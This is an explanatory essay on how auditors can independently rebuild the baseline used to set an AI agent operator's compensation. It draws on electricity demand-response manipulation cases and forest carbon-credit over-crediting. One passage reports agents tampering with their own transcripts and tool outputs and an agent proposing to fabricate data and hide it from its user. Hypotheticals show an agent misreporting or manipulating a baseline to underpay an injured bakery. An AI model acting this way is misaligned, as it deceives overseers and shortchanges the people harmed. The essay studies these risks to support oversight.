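# Independently reconstructing the baseline used to compute an AI agent's compensation

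## What a compensation baseline is, and why the payer should not set it alone

Compensation is money that one party pays another to make up for a loss. The baseline is what would have happened to the injured party without the harmful action, and the loss is the gap between the baseline and what did happen. Nobody can observe the baseline, because the harmful action took place, so somebody has to estimate it. Whoever does so largely decides how much is paid.

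Judges, accountants and insurers have long estimated baselines, and AI agents raise the same problem in a new setting. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by using software tools, for example to place orders, edit databases, book transport or make payments. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and is responsible for its payments. The injured party is the person or organisation that the agent's action left worse off. An agent that can make payments could in principle also work out what its operator owes for a mistake and send the money, in which case it would be supplying the baseline too. The claimed baseline is the figure that the agent or its operator puts forward. An auditor is anyone who checks or rebuilds that figure independently of both of them, such as a court-appointed accountant, and the auditor's own figure is the reconstructed baseline.

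### The loss formula

*Reference Guide on Estimation of Economic Damages* (Allen, Brain and Lacerda, 2025), a chapter of a manual on scientific evidence for US courts, defines economic damages as the difference between the position the claimant would hold if the harmful act had not occurred and the position the claimant holds now. The imagined course of events without the harmful act is called the but-for world. It differs from the real world only in the harmful act and its consequences, and the law adds that those consequences must be reasonably foreseeable. If a firm's largest customer went bankrupt for unrelated reasons in the same month as the harmful act, the customer also goes bankrupt in the but-for world, and the payer owes nothing for that loss.

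Where the harm lasts for several periods, the loss is a sum:

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (B_t - A_t)$$

Here $T$ is the number of periods, $B_t$ is what the injured party would have earned in period $t$ in the but-for world, and $A_t$ is what it actually earned. Allen and colleagues subtract any costs that the harmful act spared the claimant, so the sum uses profit instead of sales. A shop that sells less, for example, also buys less stock. Courts may add interest on past losses and discount future ones, but the formula leaves out these adjustments because they change little over a few weeks.

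Now let the payer use a claimed baseline $\hat{B}_t$ in place of the true one. The payment becomes

$$P = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\hat{B}_t - A_t)$$

and subtracting it from the loss gives

$$L - P = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (B_t - \hat{B}_t).$$

Once both sides agree on what the injured party really earned, the underpayment equals the true baseline minus the claimed one, regardless of those earnings. Lowering the claimed baseline by a pound lowers the payment by a pound. This holds until the payment reaches zero, since nobody expects the injured party to pay the operator.

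### A bakery loses its delivery slot

Suppose several food businesses share a delivery depot, and the company that runs it has an AI agent assign the delivery slots. The agent moves a bakery's slot for eight weeks, during which the bakery makes an undisputed profit of £4,000 a week. The agent tells the bakery that it would have made £4,500 a week without the move, and offers to pay the difference of £500 a week, or £4,000 in total.

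The bakery's books go back further.

| Period | Length | Profit per week |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier weeks | 8 weeks | £6,000 |
| Weeks just before the move | 4 weeks | £4,500 |
| Weeks with the moved slot | 8 weeks | £4,000 |

The claimed baseline matches the four most recent weeks exactly. A baseline of £6,000 would put the loss at £16,000, four times the offer. The books alone cannot show which figure, if either, is right, because they don't record why profit fell a month before the move. Trade may have been slack, the bakery may have lost a customer, or the agent may already have done something that hurt it.

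The loss is a fairly small difference between two larger numbers, so a modest error in the baseline causes a large error in the payment. Lowering the claimed baseline by about 2%, from £4,500 to £4,400, cuts the offer by 20%, from £4,000 to £3,200. A baseline of £4,000 reduces the offer to zero. An injured party could easily let a 2% disagreement about last month's trade pass without noticing how much it reduces the payment.

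### The case against letting the payer decide

The payer has a motive to set the baseline low, because a lower baseline reduces the compensation it owes. UK motor insurance, though it involved no AI agent, shows what can happen when the payer also sets the figure. When a car is stolen, the baseline is its condition just before the theft. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that some insurers had made automatic deductions for damage they assumed the car already had. Owners who had looked after their cars lost the most. In September 2025, the FCA estimated that 270,000 motorists would receive £200 million for underpaid claims, an average of about £740 each. In March 2024, an FCA review had found evidence that some firms offered less than the vehicle was worth and in some cases raised the offer only when the customer complained.

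This can happen without anyone lying, because a default assumption that favours the payer is enough, and its effect recurs on every claim. The depot's agent might be following a rule that treats the last four weeks as normal trade. The rule would produce £4,500 whether someone chose it to save money or because it was the simplest to write.

The payer also tends to hold the evidence. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) notes that a claim against an agent may depend on logs the provider holds, so the user must get proof from the party facing the claim. The agent may also have interfered with those logs. The paper cites an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The investigators found agents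 researching ways to tamper with their transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts under review, agents had altered what their tool calls returned.

In another episode from the same paper, OpenAI observed an agent during training write a task summary that proposed inventing missing historical data and concealing this from the user. This episode is more relevant to baselines because they are calculated from historical data. An agent that would invent such data for one task might also do so when calculating a baseline. Neither episode involved compensation, and neither shows how often agents would misstate a debt.

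A decent argument for letting the payer set the baseline alone is that it often knows more than anyone else about what happened and can settle a small claim in minutes at almost no cost. The depot company, for example, has the full history of slot assignments, which an outside accountant would have to request. That seems a good reason to treat the payer's figure as evidence and to demand the data behind it, but it is a weak reason to make the figure final.

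If the injured party set the baseline instead, the bias would run the other way. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a payment system for agent errors, designed on the assumption that an operator may have an economic motive to delay compensation and a claimant may exaggerate the loss. The bakery could say that it had been about to earn £7,000 a week rather than £6,000, which would add £8,000 to its claim under the same formula. This is why the baseline needs an auditor, who gains nothing from either figure.

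### Misreporting a baseline and changing it

An agent can influence the baseline through what it reports and what it does. When it misreports, for example by inventing figures or leaving out good weeks, the true baseline $B_t$ stays the same but the stated baseline $\hat{B}_t$ falls below it. An auditor with sound records can find the gap.

Changing the baseline means acting, usually before the harm, so that an honest calculation gives a lower figure. Such an act can lower the true baseline itself. Suppose that a month before the move, the depot's agent had told a chain of cafés that the bakery could no longer deliver before opening time, and the chain had switched supplier for good. From then on the bakery really would have earned less, with or without the change of slot. $B_t$ has fallen, the agent reports it accurately, and $L - P$ is zero. An auditor who compares only the weeks with the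 moved slot against those same weeks without the move will find no underpayment.

An agent can also change only the measured baseline. Suppose instead that it had given the bakery poor slots for four weeks, and that without the later move the bakery would have regained its old slot and its old profits. Its but-for profit would then be as high as before. Anyone who estimated that profit from the last four weeks would still get £4,500, even though the records contained no false entries.

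Both stories are hypothetical, and the facts of the case so far don't support either. They matter because honesty checks catch only misreporting. An agent that never says anything false can still leave the bakery underpaid, even unintentionally. For example, an agent that arranges slots to save fuel might give one firm bad hours for a month and then, also to save fuel, move it altogether.

### How things stand in 2026

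Agents that compute and pay their own compensation are still mostly a proposal. Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) write in *Quantifying Trust* that agent transactions have no standard for settlement, and that in most deployments the user pays the fee in advance and carries the remaining risk. Current designs, including theirs, rely on money in escrow and on signed or otherwise checkable records, and none estimates what a business would have earned. Verifiable agent insurance pays a sum that the provider set in advance for breaking a given rule, regardless of how much the user lost. The bonded system of Bindschaedler and colleagues excludes uncapped downstream effects, so it would cover the bakery's lost profit only if the contract had capped that loss in advance and specified the evidence needed to prove it.

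Existing arrangements for compensation are mostly contract terms, which limit what model suppliers will pay. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* exclude lost profits and cap the remaining liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, except for indemnities, which on Anthropic's side cover third-party intellectual property claims. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement also excludes lost profits and caps liability at the customer's payments over the 12 months before the event. Its exceptions include gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Beyond such terms, users depend on goodwill. When a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's production database in 2025, the customer had nothing firmer to rely on than the chief executive's public promise of a refund.

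These caps apply between a provider and its customer. Here the customer is the depot company, and the bakery is a third party with no contract with the provider. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that where no contract deals with harm to third parties, any remedy they have comes only from the common law.

Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted a legal statement for England and Wales on non-deliberate AI harms. They wrote it for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that explains how English law applies to new technology. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, by Whittaker, summarises the July 2026 text. An AI system is not a legal person, so responsibility falls on people and companies. Parties to a contract may freely limit their liability, and negligence is the main route where no contract exists. According to the statement, the usual but-for test of causation can generally be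 applied to AI without particular difficulty. The test establishes whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, but calculating the size of the loss still requires a baseline.

The United States has no federal statute on agent liability, though existing rules tend to treat the software as the tool of whoever uses it, according to *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an overview by the law firm Dickinson Wright. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the fit between existing liability rules and AI harms more broadly as uncertain, partly because developers, deployers and users share responsibility. Insurance may not cover these harms. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the UK disputes firm Stewarts, warns that an operator's errors-and-omissions policy will generally require a wrongful act by the operator, and that some insurers have begun to exclude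 AI from general liability cover.

This probably means that the depot company has to pay the bakery itself, with little to recover from the model's provider and no certainty that an insurer would cover the loss. Each pound added to the baseline would then cost the company a pound.

### The order of the auditor's work

Allen and colleagues put one task ahead of all estimation in a damages study: turning the legal account of the harmful event into an analysis of its economic effect. In *Comcast Corp. v. Behrend* (2013) the US Supreme Court faulted an expert's damages model for failing to measure the damage that came from the particular wrong at issue. Careful statistics cannot rescue an answer to the wrong question. The bakery's auditor has extra work around that task, because the payer's own system made the offer and may have shaped the evidence. The steps run in this order:

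1. Look for ways in which the agent, the depot company or the bakery could have shifted the baseline.
2. Settle who computes the baseline, and who pays that person.
3. Specify the but-for world: what the agent would have done with the slot instead, and from what moment.
4. Secure the depot's and the bakery's records against alteration.
5. Estimate the bakery's but-for profit with the help of firms that the move did not affect.
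6. If a saved copy of the agent and its environment exists, run it again without the move.
7. Test the agent's figure of £4,500 against the results.
8. Set payment rules under which the agent gains nothing by understating the baseline.
9. Decide what the depot company should pay while the baseline remains uncertain.

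## How a party can shift the baseline it is measured against

The best records of people shifting a baseline come from electricity markets. In demand response, a grid operator pays large customers to use less electricity when demand is high. A meter can't record power that a customer chose not to use, so the operator estimates what the customer would have used, mostly from the customer's recent consumption. It then pays for the difference between this baseline and what the customer actually drew from the grid. If the baseline for an hour is 19 MW and the customer draws 16 MW, the operator pays for 3 MW. The loss formula uses the same subtraction, baseline minus actual.

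Demand response customers and sellers of carbon credits gain from a high baseline because they receive the payment. The operator of an agent that has harmed someone makes the payment, so it gains from a low baseline instead. A paper mill made its past consumption look higher to get more money. An agent could reduce its operator's payment by making the bakery's past profit look lower, while the bakery, which receives the money, has the same incentive as the mill. None of the electricity cases involved an AI agent.

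### The Rumford and Lincoln paper mills

In 2005 ISO New England, which runs the grid in six US states, began paying customers for cuts in electricity use that they had offered a day ahead. A new customer's baseline was its average hourly draw from the grid between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. over its first five business days. After that, the baseline was a rolling average updated with each day's meter readings. The average excluded days on which ISO New England accepted the customer's offer, presumably because real cuts on those days would have lowered the baseline.

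The rules allowed offers as low as $50 per megawatt-hour. Market prices in those hours were nearly always higher, so a $50 offer was almost sure to be accepted. A customer that made one every day could keep its first baseline indefinitely.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates US wholesale electricity markets, investigated several customers who had noticed this. According to FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) against the consultancy Competitive Energy Services (CES), the plan for the Rumford paper mill in Maine worked as follows:

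1. The mill used about 95 MW and relied mainly on its own 110 MW generator, so it normally drew little from the grid.
2. Richard Silkman, who managed CES, proposed running the generator at a lower level while ISO New England measured the baseline. On five business days in July 2007, the mill cut its output by 30–40 MW shortly before 7 a.m. and restored it at 6 p.m. Its draw from the grid rose to 30–45 MW in those hours, then fell back to 5–10 MW.
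3. The replacement power cost the mill about $120,000.
4. From 31 July the mill ran its generator as usual and offered a cut at the minimum price on almost every working day. ISO New England accepted nearly all of these offers, so the baseline hardly moved.
5. ISO New England paid for the gap between the inflated baseline and the mill's ordinary consumption. This came to $36,193 on the first day and $3.34 million by February 2008.

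Rumford kept 85% of the money, CES received 5%, and the rest went to Constellation, the firm that had enrolled the mill. At the first day's rate, Rumford's share would have covered the $120,000 in four days.

The generator broke down in November 2007, and CES asked how the mill should take part during the outage. ISO New England didn't know how the mill had produced its July baseline and advised CES to restore it. An auditor who reuses a figure from an earlier settlement could make the same mistake.

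FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) against the Lincoln mill, also in Maine, describes much the same conduct on a smaller scale. The mill cut a generator's output by 3 MW during the measured hours, which raised the mill's draw from the grid from about 16 MW to 19 MW and cost about $10,000. It also checked with Constellation that successful daily offers would freeze the baseline. ISO New England paid $445,901 for Lincoln's supposed reductions in demand, and the mill received $379,016 of that.

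Lincoln's offers failed on only seven days, five of them because it missed the deadline, but those days lowered its baseline from 19.39 MW to 17.73 MW, removing more than half of the inflation. The scheme therefore depended on keeping ordinary days out of the baseline.

In January 2008, ISO New England told market participants that some customers had learned to profit from inflated baselines. It kept the baseline formula, because a new one could have taken more than a year to design and approve, but in February it raised the minimum offer from $50 to $121. Lincoln's last successful offer was on 7 February.

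### What the mills said in their defence

Lincoln acknowledged cutting its generator's output but denied fraud. It argued that no rule covered how to treat its own generation, and that the old generator was too unreliable to count as part of normal operations. It also argued that the generator had already been reducing the mill's demand on the grid, so the baseline should show the mill's demand without it. FERC rejected these arguments. Its staff had found only five relevant outages between April 2006 and July 2007, and a Lincoln witness had testified that the mill would probably not have cut the generator's output if it had not joined the program.

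CES had a better argument. Rumford bought and sold power in amounts that changed from hour to hour, and CES challenged anyone to say what the mill's "normal" baseline was. Auditors will often face this problem, but they can establish that someone shifted a baseline without first knowing what the right baseline is. FERC only had to ask whether, given fuel and power prices that week, the mill would have cut its generator in those hours if nobody had been measuring. The mill bought $120,000 of power that it could have made more cheaply itself, and only during the measured hours. FERC could find no purpose for this other than shifting the baseline.

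### How the cases ended

FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) closed the Rumford case in March 2013. The mill admitted the facts, neither admitted nor denied fraud, and agreed to return $2,836,419 and pay a $10 million penalty. Because the mill was bankrupt, FERC accepted a total of $3,036,419, which left an effective penalty of $200,000.

FERC ordered Lincoln to pay a $5 million penalty and return the $379,016. Lincoln, CES and Silkman continued to contest the case, denying the allegations and arguing, among other things, that FERC had given no fair notice (Bangor Daily News, 2016). In April 2016, a federal court refused to dismiss FERC's two lawsuits, one against Lincoln and one against CES and Silkman, according to Troutman Energy Report's *U.S. District Court for Massachusetts Denies Motions to Dismiss FERC Penalty Enforcement*. By then Lincoln was also bankrupt.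 Under FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016), both sums became claims against its estate, with the penalty ranking behind other debts.

The original fines were $7.5 million for CES and $1.25 million for Silkman. Their spokesman complained to the Press Herald that they had not been able to cross-examine witnesses. They settled in November 2020, more than 13 years after the baseline week. FERC's *All Civil Penalty Actions 2020* lists final penalties of $708,159 for CES, which also returned its $166,841, and $600,000 for Silkman. Because all these cases ended in settlements, the finding of fraud is FERC's alone.

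Disputes over savings that never happened have since involved much larger sums. In April 2026 FERC ordered American Efficient and related companies to pay a $722 million penalty and return about $410 million, after finding that their energy efficiency project did not reduce energy use.

### The lights at Camden Yards

Enerwise, a company that managed demand response for its customers, had a baseline of only two hours, whereas the mills had to preserve an old baseline for months. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) with Enerwise covers its work for the Maryland Stadium Authority, which owns the Camden Yards baseball park in Baltimore. PJM, the area's grid company, paid Enerwise a fixed annual sum for promising to cut demand in emergencies. One method PJM allowed for measuring a cut compared consumption during the event with consumption in the two hours before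 it.

The authority's staff said that in May 2009 Enerwise told them to switch on whatever they could before an event, which made the later drop look bigger. PJM had just introduced compulsory tests, and a company that failed one would owe 120% of the revenue tied to the shortfall. Enerwise had also promised 4.6 MW based on two generators that it knew might cut out if they ran together. It sent an engineer to set up a temporary fix for the August 2009 test, so the test measured a capability that the stadium did not have on other days.

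The practice became known because people in Baltimore could see the stadium lights. On 24 September 2010, a day without a home game, the lights came on just after PJM announced an emergency starting in two hours. PJM noticed the irregular consumption and paid nothing for the extra load. Enerwise settled in June 2013 without admitting or denying a violation. It paid a $780,000 penalty, agreed to spend $500,000 on metering and control equipment, and returned $20,726 in profit from 1.8 MW that the generators could not reliably supply.

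Testing rules are still changing. In November 2025, according to Troutman Energy Report, FERC accepted stricter conditions from MISO, another grid company, for customers that want to skip a real test.

### How common inflation was

Enforcement cases can't show how common a practice is, because they include only the parties who got caught. In *Money for Nothing*, Chen and Kleit (2016) looked for inflated baselines in the records of all 71 customers in the Philadelphia area whose offers PJM accepted between January 2010 and August 2011, including colleges, hospitals, shops and other businesses. The data covered 25,679 hours in which PJM had called on one of them to cut its electricity use. PJM calculated the baseline for a weekday by taking the five most recent weekdays without a cut and averaging the four with the highest use.

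Chen and Kleit first tested whether baselines rose as customers gained experience. The average baseline rose by 15%, while peak demand in the area rose by only 1–2%. They concluded that customers were learning to inflate their baselines.

The 15% is weaker evidence than it looks because many small customers dropped out during the first winter, which would raise the average baseline even if no customer's baseline changed. Chen and Kleit also ran a regression that avoids this problem by comparing each customer with itself. An extra hour of experience was associated with a baseline about 0.9 kWh higher, compared with 9.3 kWh in the simple regression. At that rate, a thousand hours would add about 0.9 MW to an average baseline of 11.8 MW, or roughly 8%. However, the regression has no separate term for the passage of time, so a growing business would produce the same pattern.

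Their other test concerns the days on which a party chooses to offer cuts. In their hypothetical example, a ship factory uses 100 MW on Mondays and Tuesdays, when it makes steel, and 60 MW for the rest of the week. If it offers a 40 MW cut every Wednesday to Friday, only the steel days count towards its baseline, so it is paid for a 40 MW cut without changing anything it does.

Weather creates similar openings. On a mild day after a hot spell, power is cheap, so a customer that responds to prices has little reason to offer a cut. But its baseline still reflects the hot days, so PJM would pay for a drop that the weather had caused. Chen and Kleit found that newcomers tended to avoid such days while experienced customers sought them out. They estimated that customers switch after about 500 hours of experience, or perhaps three months. That estimate comes from one of their three models of the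 decision to offer a cut. The same calculation with the coefficients of the other two gives 12 to 14 hours, about one day of cuts, so the evidence that customers learn to seek out these days is stronger than the evidence for how quickly they learn.

Some of this could be honest error. Averaging the four highest days out of five overstates normal use. If a customer uses 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 MW on five ordinary days, its true average is 12 MW but its baseline is 12.5 MW, so it appears to have cut its use by 4% without doing anything. But that error is present from the first day, so it doesn't explain why customers changed the days they chose. One innocent explanation is that they may have learned that air conditioning is easiest to turn down in mild weather. Chen and Kleit had no data on consumption outside the paid hours, so they could not check whether anyone had raised it on purpose. They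 report that customers could ask PJM to adjust the baseline for temperature but seldom did.

Another objection, which the economist Chao raised in 2011, is that businesses expecting to use less power in future have more reason to sign up, because their past use gives them a generous baseline. They are then paid for a decline that was coming anyway, even if they manipulate nothing. Chen and Kleit reply that this should have made baselines fall over time, whereas the baselines in their study rose. That is a fair answer about the trend, but it doesn't show that the baselines were accurate to begin with. The study gives decent evidence that customers in one area learned to choose favourable days, but its estimate of how much this inflated their baselines is much less certain.

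### When shifting the baseline pays

A customer that inflates its baseline spends money now for a gain that depends on future events. Ellman and Xiao (2021), in *Incentives to Manipulate Demand Response Baselines With Uncertain Event Schedules*, modelled a customer that knows only the probability of an event on each day. The baseline is the average of the last $N$ days without an event, and the rebate is $r$ per unit of reduction. Let $M_t$ be the expected number of future events whose baseline will include day $t$. One extra unit of consumption on day $t$ raises each of those baselines by $1/N$, so the expected gain is

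$$\frac{M_t \, r}{N}.$$

The customer profits from adding consumption until the next unit costs more than the rebate it adds. With a five-day baseline, a rebate of $1 per kWh and two expected events, each extra kWh adds 40 cents in rebates, so wasting power is profitable whenever it costs less than 40 cents per kWh. The formula assumes that the customer pays a penalty for exceeding its baseline during an event.

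The average excludes event days, so frequent events keep an inflated day in the baseline for longer. In Rumford's scheme, an extreme case, five measured days set the baseline for about 130 working days, so each extra megawatt-hour during the baseline week added about 26 megawatt-hours to the baseline total over those 130 days.

The same arithmetic applies to the bakery, with the sign reversed. The depot's agent averages the four weeks before the move and applies the result to eight weeks of harm. Each pound of profit the bakery loses in those four weeks lowers the weekly baseline by 25p and the total payment by £2. If the agent averaged 12 weeks instead, the same pound would lower the payment by only 67p.

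In some ways, an agent could shift the baseline more easily than the mill did. Rumford had to spend $120,000 of its own, whereas a poor delivery slot mainly hurts the bakery. Ellman and Xiao's customer also has to guess when the next event will come, while an agent that schedules the harmful move knows the date. But an agent has no reason to shift the baseline unless its goals or training reward low compensation, and the depot company would lose rent if its tenants left. Ellman and Xiao note that automated controls acting for a customer could inflate a baseline just as the customer could. Payment rules can be designed to weaken the incentive, but an auditor usually arrives after the rules have had their effect.

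### Four routes and their warning signs

The electricity cases and the ship factory show three general ways to shift a baseline. The fourth is an inference, because these schemes compared each customer only with its own past consumption.

| Route | In electricity | At the depot | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the reference period | The mills cut their generators, and the stadium switched on its lights | The agent gives the bakery poor slots before moving it | Behaviour changes when the measured period starts, at a cost and for no clear business reason |
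| Freezing a favourable baseline | Daily offers kept ordinary days out of the average | The agent leaves every compensated week out of the average, so £4,500 also governs later claims | The baseline stands still while prices, seasons and sales move, and most periods fall under an exclusion |
| Choosing when to be measured | The ship factory offers cuts only on its low-use days | The agent schedules the move just after the bakery's slow season | The loss changes sharply when the auditor shifts the reference period by a few weeks |
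| Influencing the comparison group | No example | The agent also worsens the slots of tenants with whom the auditor compares the bakery | The comparison firms do worse than similar firms beyond the agent's reach |

Each sign can also have an innocent cause, such as a generator needing repairs or a delivery company changing its routes because of roadworks. Records made at the time help to distinguish these causes from attempts to shift the baseline. FERC's staff pointed out that no document from 2007 showed CES reading the rules as it later claimed it had. An auditor can likewise check what reason the agent logged when it acted and whether that reason fits the facts known then.

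FERC had to show intent because its rule against manipulation requires it. The auditor has an easier task in this respect, since finding the right baseline only requires excluding the distorted period, regardless of why it became distorted. This matters because an agent's purposes may be hard to establish.

The bakery's auditor asks the depot company for its slot history and finds a change that the books did not show. A month before the move, in the week the bakery's profit fell, the agent delayed the departure of its deliveries from 5:00 to 5:40 a.m. The agent logged fuel savings as the reason and left the other tenants' slots almost unchanged. This is a warning sign of the first kind in the table, but it doesn't prove that the later departure caused the fall in profit, since trade may have slackened in the same week. If the later departure caused the whole fall, the bakery lost £6,000 of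 profit in the four weeks before the move, and the agent's offer would deprive it of another £12,000 in compensation.

The auditor also checks the bakery, which could have made the eight earlier weeks look better by putting off repairs or bills. The bakery did not yet know about the move during those weeks, so it had little reason to. The auditor stops treating the four weeks before the move as normal trade, but does not yet accept £6,000 in place of £4,500.

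## Choosing who computes the baseline

The bakery's auditor has started reviewing the records, but the two sides have not agreed whose figure they will use. They could let the depot company compute the baseline, each hire an expert, agree on one neutral expert, or apply a rule that a central body publishes for all such claims. Suppose an accountant would charge £3,000 and the sides may be £12,000 apart.

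| Who computes | Cost of this claim | Missing information | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payer | Almost nothing | What the bakery knows about its own customers and orders | The payer |
| An expert for each side | £6,000, half the sum in dispute | Each expert may see only the client's records | Whoever can afford the better expert |
| One neutral expert | £3,000 | Whatever either side holds back | Neither side, unless one of them chooses and pays the expert |
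| A central body | Little per claim, but a lot to set up | Anything peculiar to the bakery | Whoever learns to exploit the rule |

Payers compute so many baselines themselves in large part because of cost, even though this can go wrong, as it did with the UK motor insurers. Hiring two experts instead of one makes sense for large claims, and it gives each a reason to look for the other's mistakes. A central rule is cheap to apply, but the paper mills made money by studying one, ISO New England's baseline formula.

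That seems to leave the neutral expert, if an outsider can rebuild a baseline well enough. Researchers have tried this on a large scale with forest carbon credits.

### Rebuilding the baselines of forest projects

A carbon credit stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide removed from the atmosphere or kept out of it. Under a scheme called REDD+, forest projects earn credits for the deforestation they prevent. The baseline is the deforestation expected without the project. Each project's developer sells the credits, so, like the paper mills, it gains from a high baseline.

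Verra, a nonprofit that approves accounting methods and issues credits, is the largest certifier of these projects. For years, a developer could choose among several approved methods, pick a reference area that had to resemble its own forest, and project that area's past deforestation into the future. Outside auditors then verified the claimed savings every one to five years.

*Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon* (West, Börner and colleagues, 2020) rebuilt the baselines of 12 projects. Each project's new baseline was the later deforestation in a synthetic control, a weighted mix of rural properties with a similar history of deforestation. Four projects consistently lost less forest than their synthetic controls. Only one of the four, Maísa, had a gap larger than those the method produced for places with no project. Even there, nearly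 40% of the roughly 50,000 credits issued may not correspond to any forest saved.

Developers could have got these results without cheating. Brazil cut deforestation sharply between 2004 and 2012, so anyone who extended the earlier trend would have set the baseline too high. The developers of the Suruí project used a model of local land use instead, and their baseline was lower than the rebuilt one. An auditor who carried the bakery's earlier £6,000 a week forward would risk the same error as the other developers.

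*Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to Peru, Colombia, Cambodia and three African countries. Inside Climate News' *Carbon Offsets to Reduce Deforestation Are Significantly Overestimating Their Impact* reports that, in the published version, eight of 26 projects showed any evidence of reducing deforestation. It also reports that developers of the 18 projects with enough public data had predicted 89 million credits by 2020, and the rebuilt baselines supported 5.4 million, or 6.1%.

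### The dispute over the rebuilt baselines

The most detailed attack on this result came from Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*. They began with the satellite data. Suppose the satellite map catches a share $R_d$ of real deforestation and wrongly marks a share $R_f$ of intact forest as cleared, and that both shares are the same in the project and its comparison area. If the areas really cleared are $D_p$ and $D_c$, then

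$$\text{measured saving} = (R_d - R_f)(D_c - D_p).$$

In a study covering drier parts of sub-Saharan Africa, the two shares were 0.19 and 0.08, so the map would show only 11% of the forest a project had saved. For wet tropical forest, figures from the map's makers imply it would show about 83%. Poor records therefore shrink a measured effect even when the person reading them has no stake in the result. In a compensation case, this would make the loss look smaller and benefit the payer.

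Mitchard and colleagues also objected to the comparison areas. One project in the Democratic Republic of Congo lay in dense rainforest, entirely inside a logging concession. None of its four comparison areas was in a concession, and three were in savanna woodland. Small changes in method also changed the results substantially. When they removed one filter from the selection of comparison areas, the result changed sign for seven project areas. A Colombian project went from 7,000 hectares less deforestation than its comparison area to 2,500 hectares more.

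Mitchard and colleagues' last complaint was about arithmetic. West and colleagues had compared their estimates with the number of credits developers predicted, rather than the smaller number Verra issued. They had also counted deforestation from before the projects began. Correcting both errors raises the supported share from 6.1% to 9.8%, which still leaves about nine credits in ten unsupported. Mitchard and colleagues don't accept 9.8% as the true share, because they think bad data and bad matches hid further savings.

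In its own review, Verra similarly complained about predictions, noting that developers often overestimate what they will achieve. The company Permian Global argued in its *Response to West et al. (2023)* that nobody had shown the synthetic controls to be more accurate than the projects' own methods. It is reasonable to ask for that evidence, since an independent baseline is still an estimate.

The critics had interests of their own. Mitchard and several co-authors worked for Space Intelligence, a forest-mapping company, and another co-author belonged to a Verra advisory group. Verra has since chosen Space Intelligence as one of the firms that will map deforestation for its new baselines, according to decarbonfuse's *Verra Selects Data Service Providers to Produce REDD Risk Maps* (2026). These interests don't make the criticism wrong, and some of it was right.

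West and other researchers, including Swinfield and Williams, answered in 2026 with *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, which combined six independent evaluations of 44 projects. They found that 36 of the projects had reduced deforestation, but that the projects together had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5).

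They then tested the complaint about satellite data. If independent maps missed a lot of deforestation, they should show less of it inside the projects than the developers' own maps did. The independent maps showed more, with a median of 0.26% of the forest lost a year against 0.17%. This answers the general complaint reasonably well, but the test used a different map from the one Mitchard and colleagues had criticized. The test also covered only the project areas, because developers had not reported deforestation rates for their reference areas.

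Another objection was that outsiders had overlooked local factors. The University of Oxford's *Unobserved confounders cannot explain the discrepancy between claimed and actual carbon offsets* describes a study in which Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues calculated how strong such factors would have to be to justify the credits claimed. For many projects, they would have to be implausibly strong.

In *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 52 projects in 12 countries and found support for 13.2% of the credits. The estimates therefore range from about 6% to 13%, with the 2026 synthesis at roughly 9%. They are not independent, because the six evaluations used by Swinfield and colleagues include both West studies and work by Tang and colleagues. Not all the studies use the same denominator, either. Still, the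 finding that most credits lacked support has held up across different maps and methods.

The estimates for single projects are much weaker. Nine large issuers account for much of the excess, and the average project claimed about four times what the evaluations supported, but three projects saved more forest than they claimed. Swinfield and colleagues suggest that buyers manage the uncertainty by spreading their purchases over several projects. The bakery can't do this because it has only one claim. Even if a neutral expert removes the payer's bias from the baseline, the baseline can still be wrong by a large amount.

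### How the developers' baselines came to be too high

The outside auditors could not reject a developer's choice of method or reference area if it met the rules. Swinfield and colleagues looked at 17 projects whose reference areas they could locate on a map. These areas were easier to reach and already less forested than the projects, so they would normally face more clearing. Replacing the researchers' comparison areas with the developers' reference areas raised the median estimate of avoided deforestation from 0.20% to 0.64% a year. Much of the remaining excess seems to have come from how developers projected future deforestation, though the researchers call this split very uncertain.

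In four projects, one of the approved methods gave estimates close to the independent ones, but developers were free to use another. West (2025) concludes in *Demystifying voluntary carbon credits* that this flexibility left ample room for manipulation.

In the bakery's case, the depot company could agree to a neutral accountant but still insist on choosing the reference weeks or the tenants to compare the bakery with. An honest accountant working from those choices could arrive at £4,500.

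### Baselines from a central body

Verra responded by taking these choices away from developers. Under its new method, VM0048, the baseline starts from the average yearly deforestation in a whole jurisdiction, such as a Brazilian state, over five or six years. *The ICVCM endorsement of project REDD*, by the carbon rating agency Calyx Global, compares this amount to a pie. A risk map shows which forests are most likely to be cleared, and each project gets a slice based on its risk. Data firms with no direct stake in the number of credits do the calculations.

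The early evidence is mostly forecasts. Calyx Global's *VM0048 after two years first credits on the horizon* estimates that 15 established Brazilian projects could issue about 40% fewer credits on average. Fontes, Silva and Platts, of the rating agency BeZero, expect the change to bring many baselines in four Brazilian states closer to their independent estimates. They warn that the risk maps imperfectly reflect local land rights and causes of deforestation, and that some projects may go out of business unless credit prices rise.

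A 40% cut may not be enough. If the claims for those 15 projects were inflated by the average factor of about four, they would still be around two and a half times what they should be after the cut. The samples differ, so this is only a rough check.

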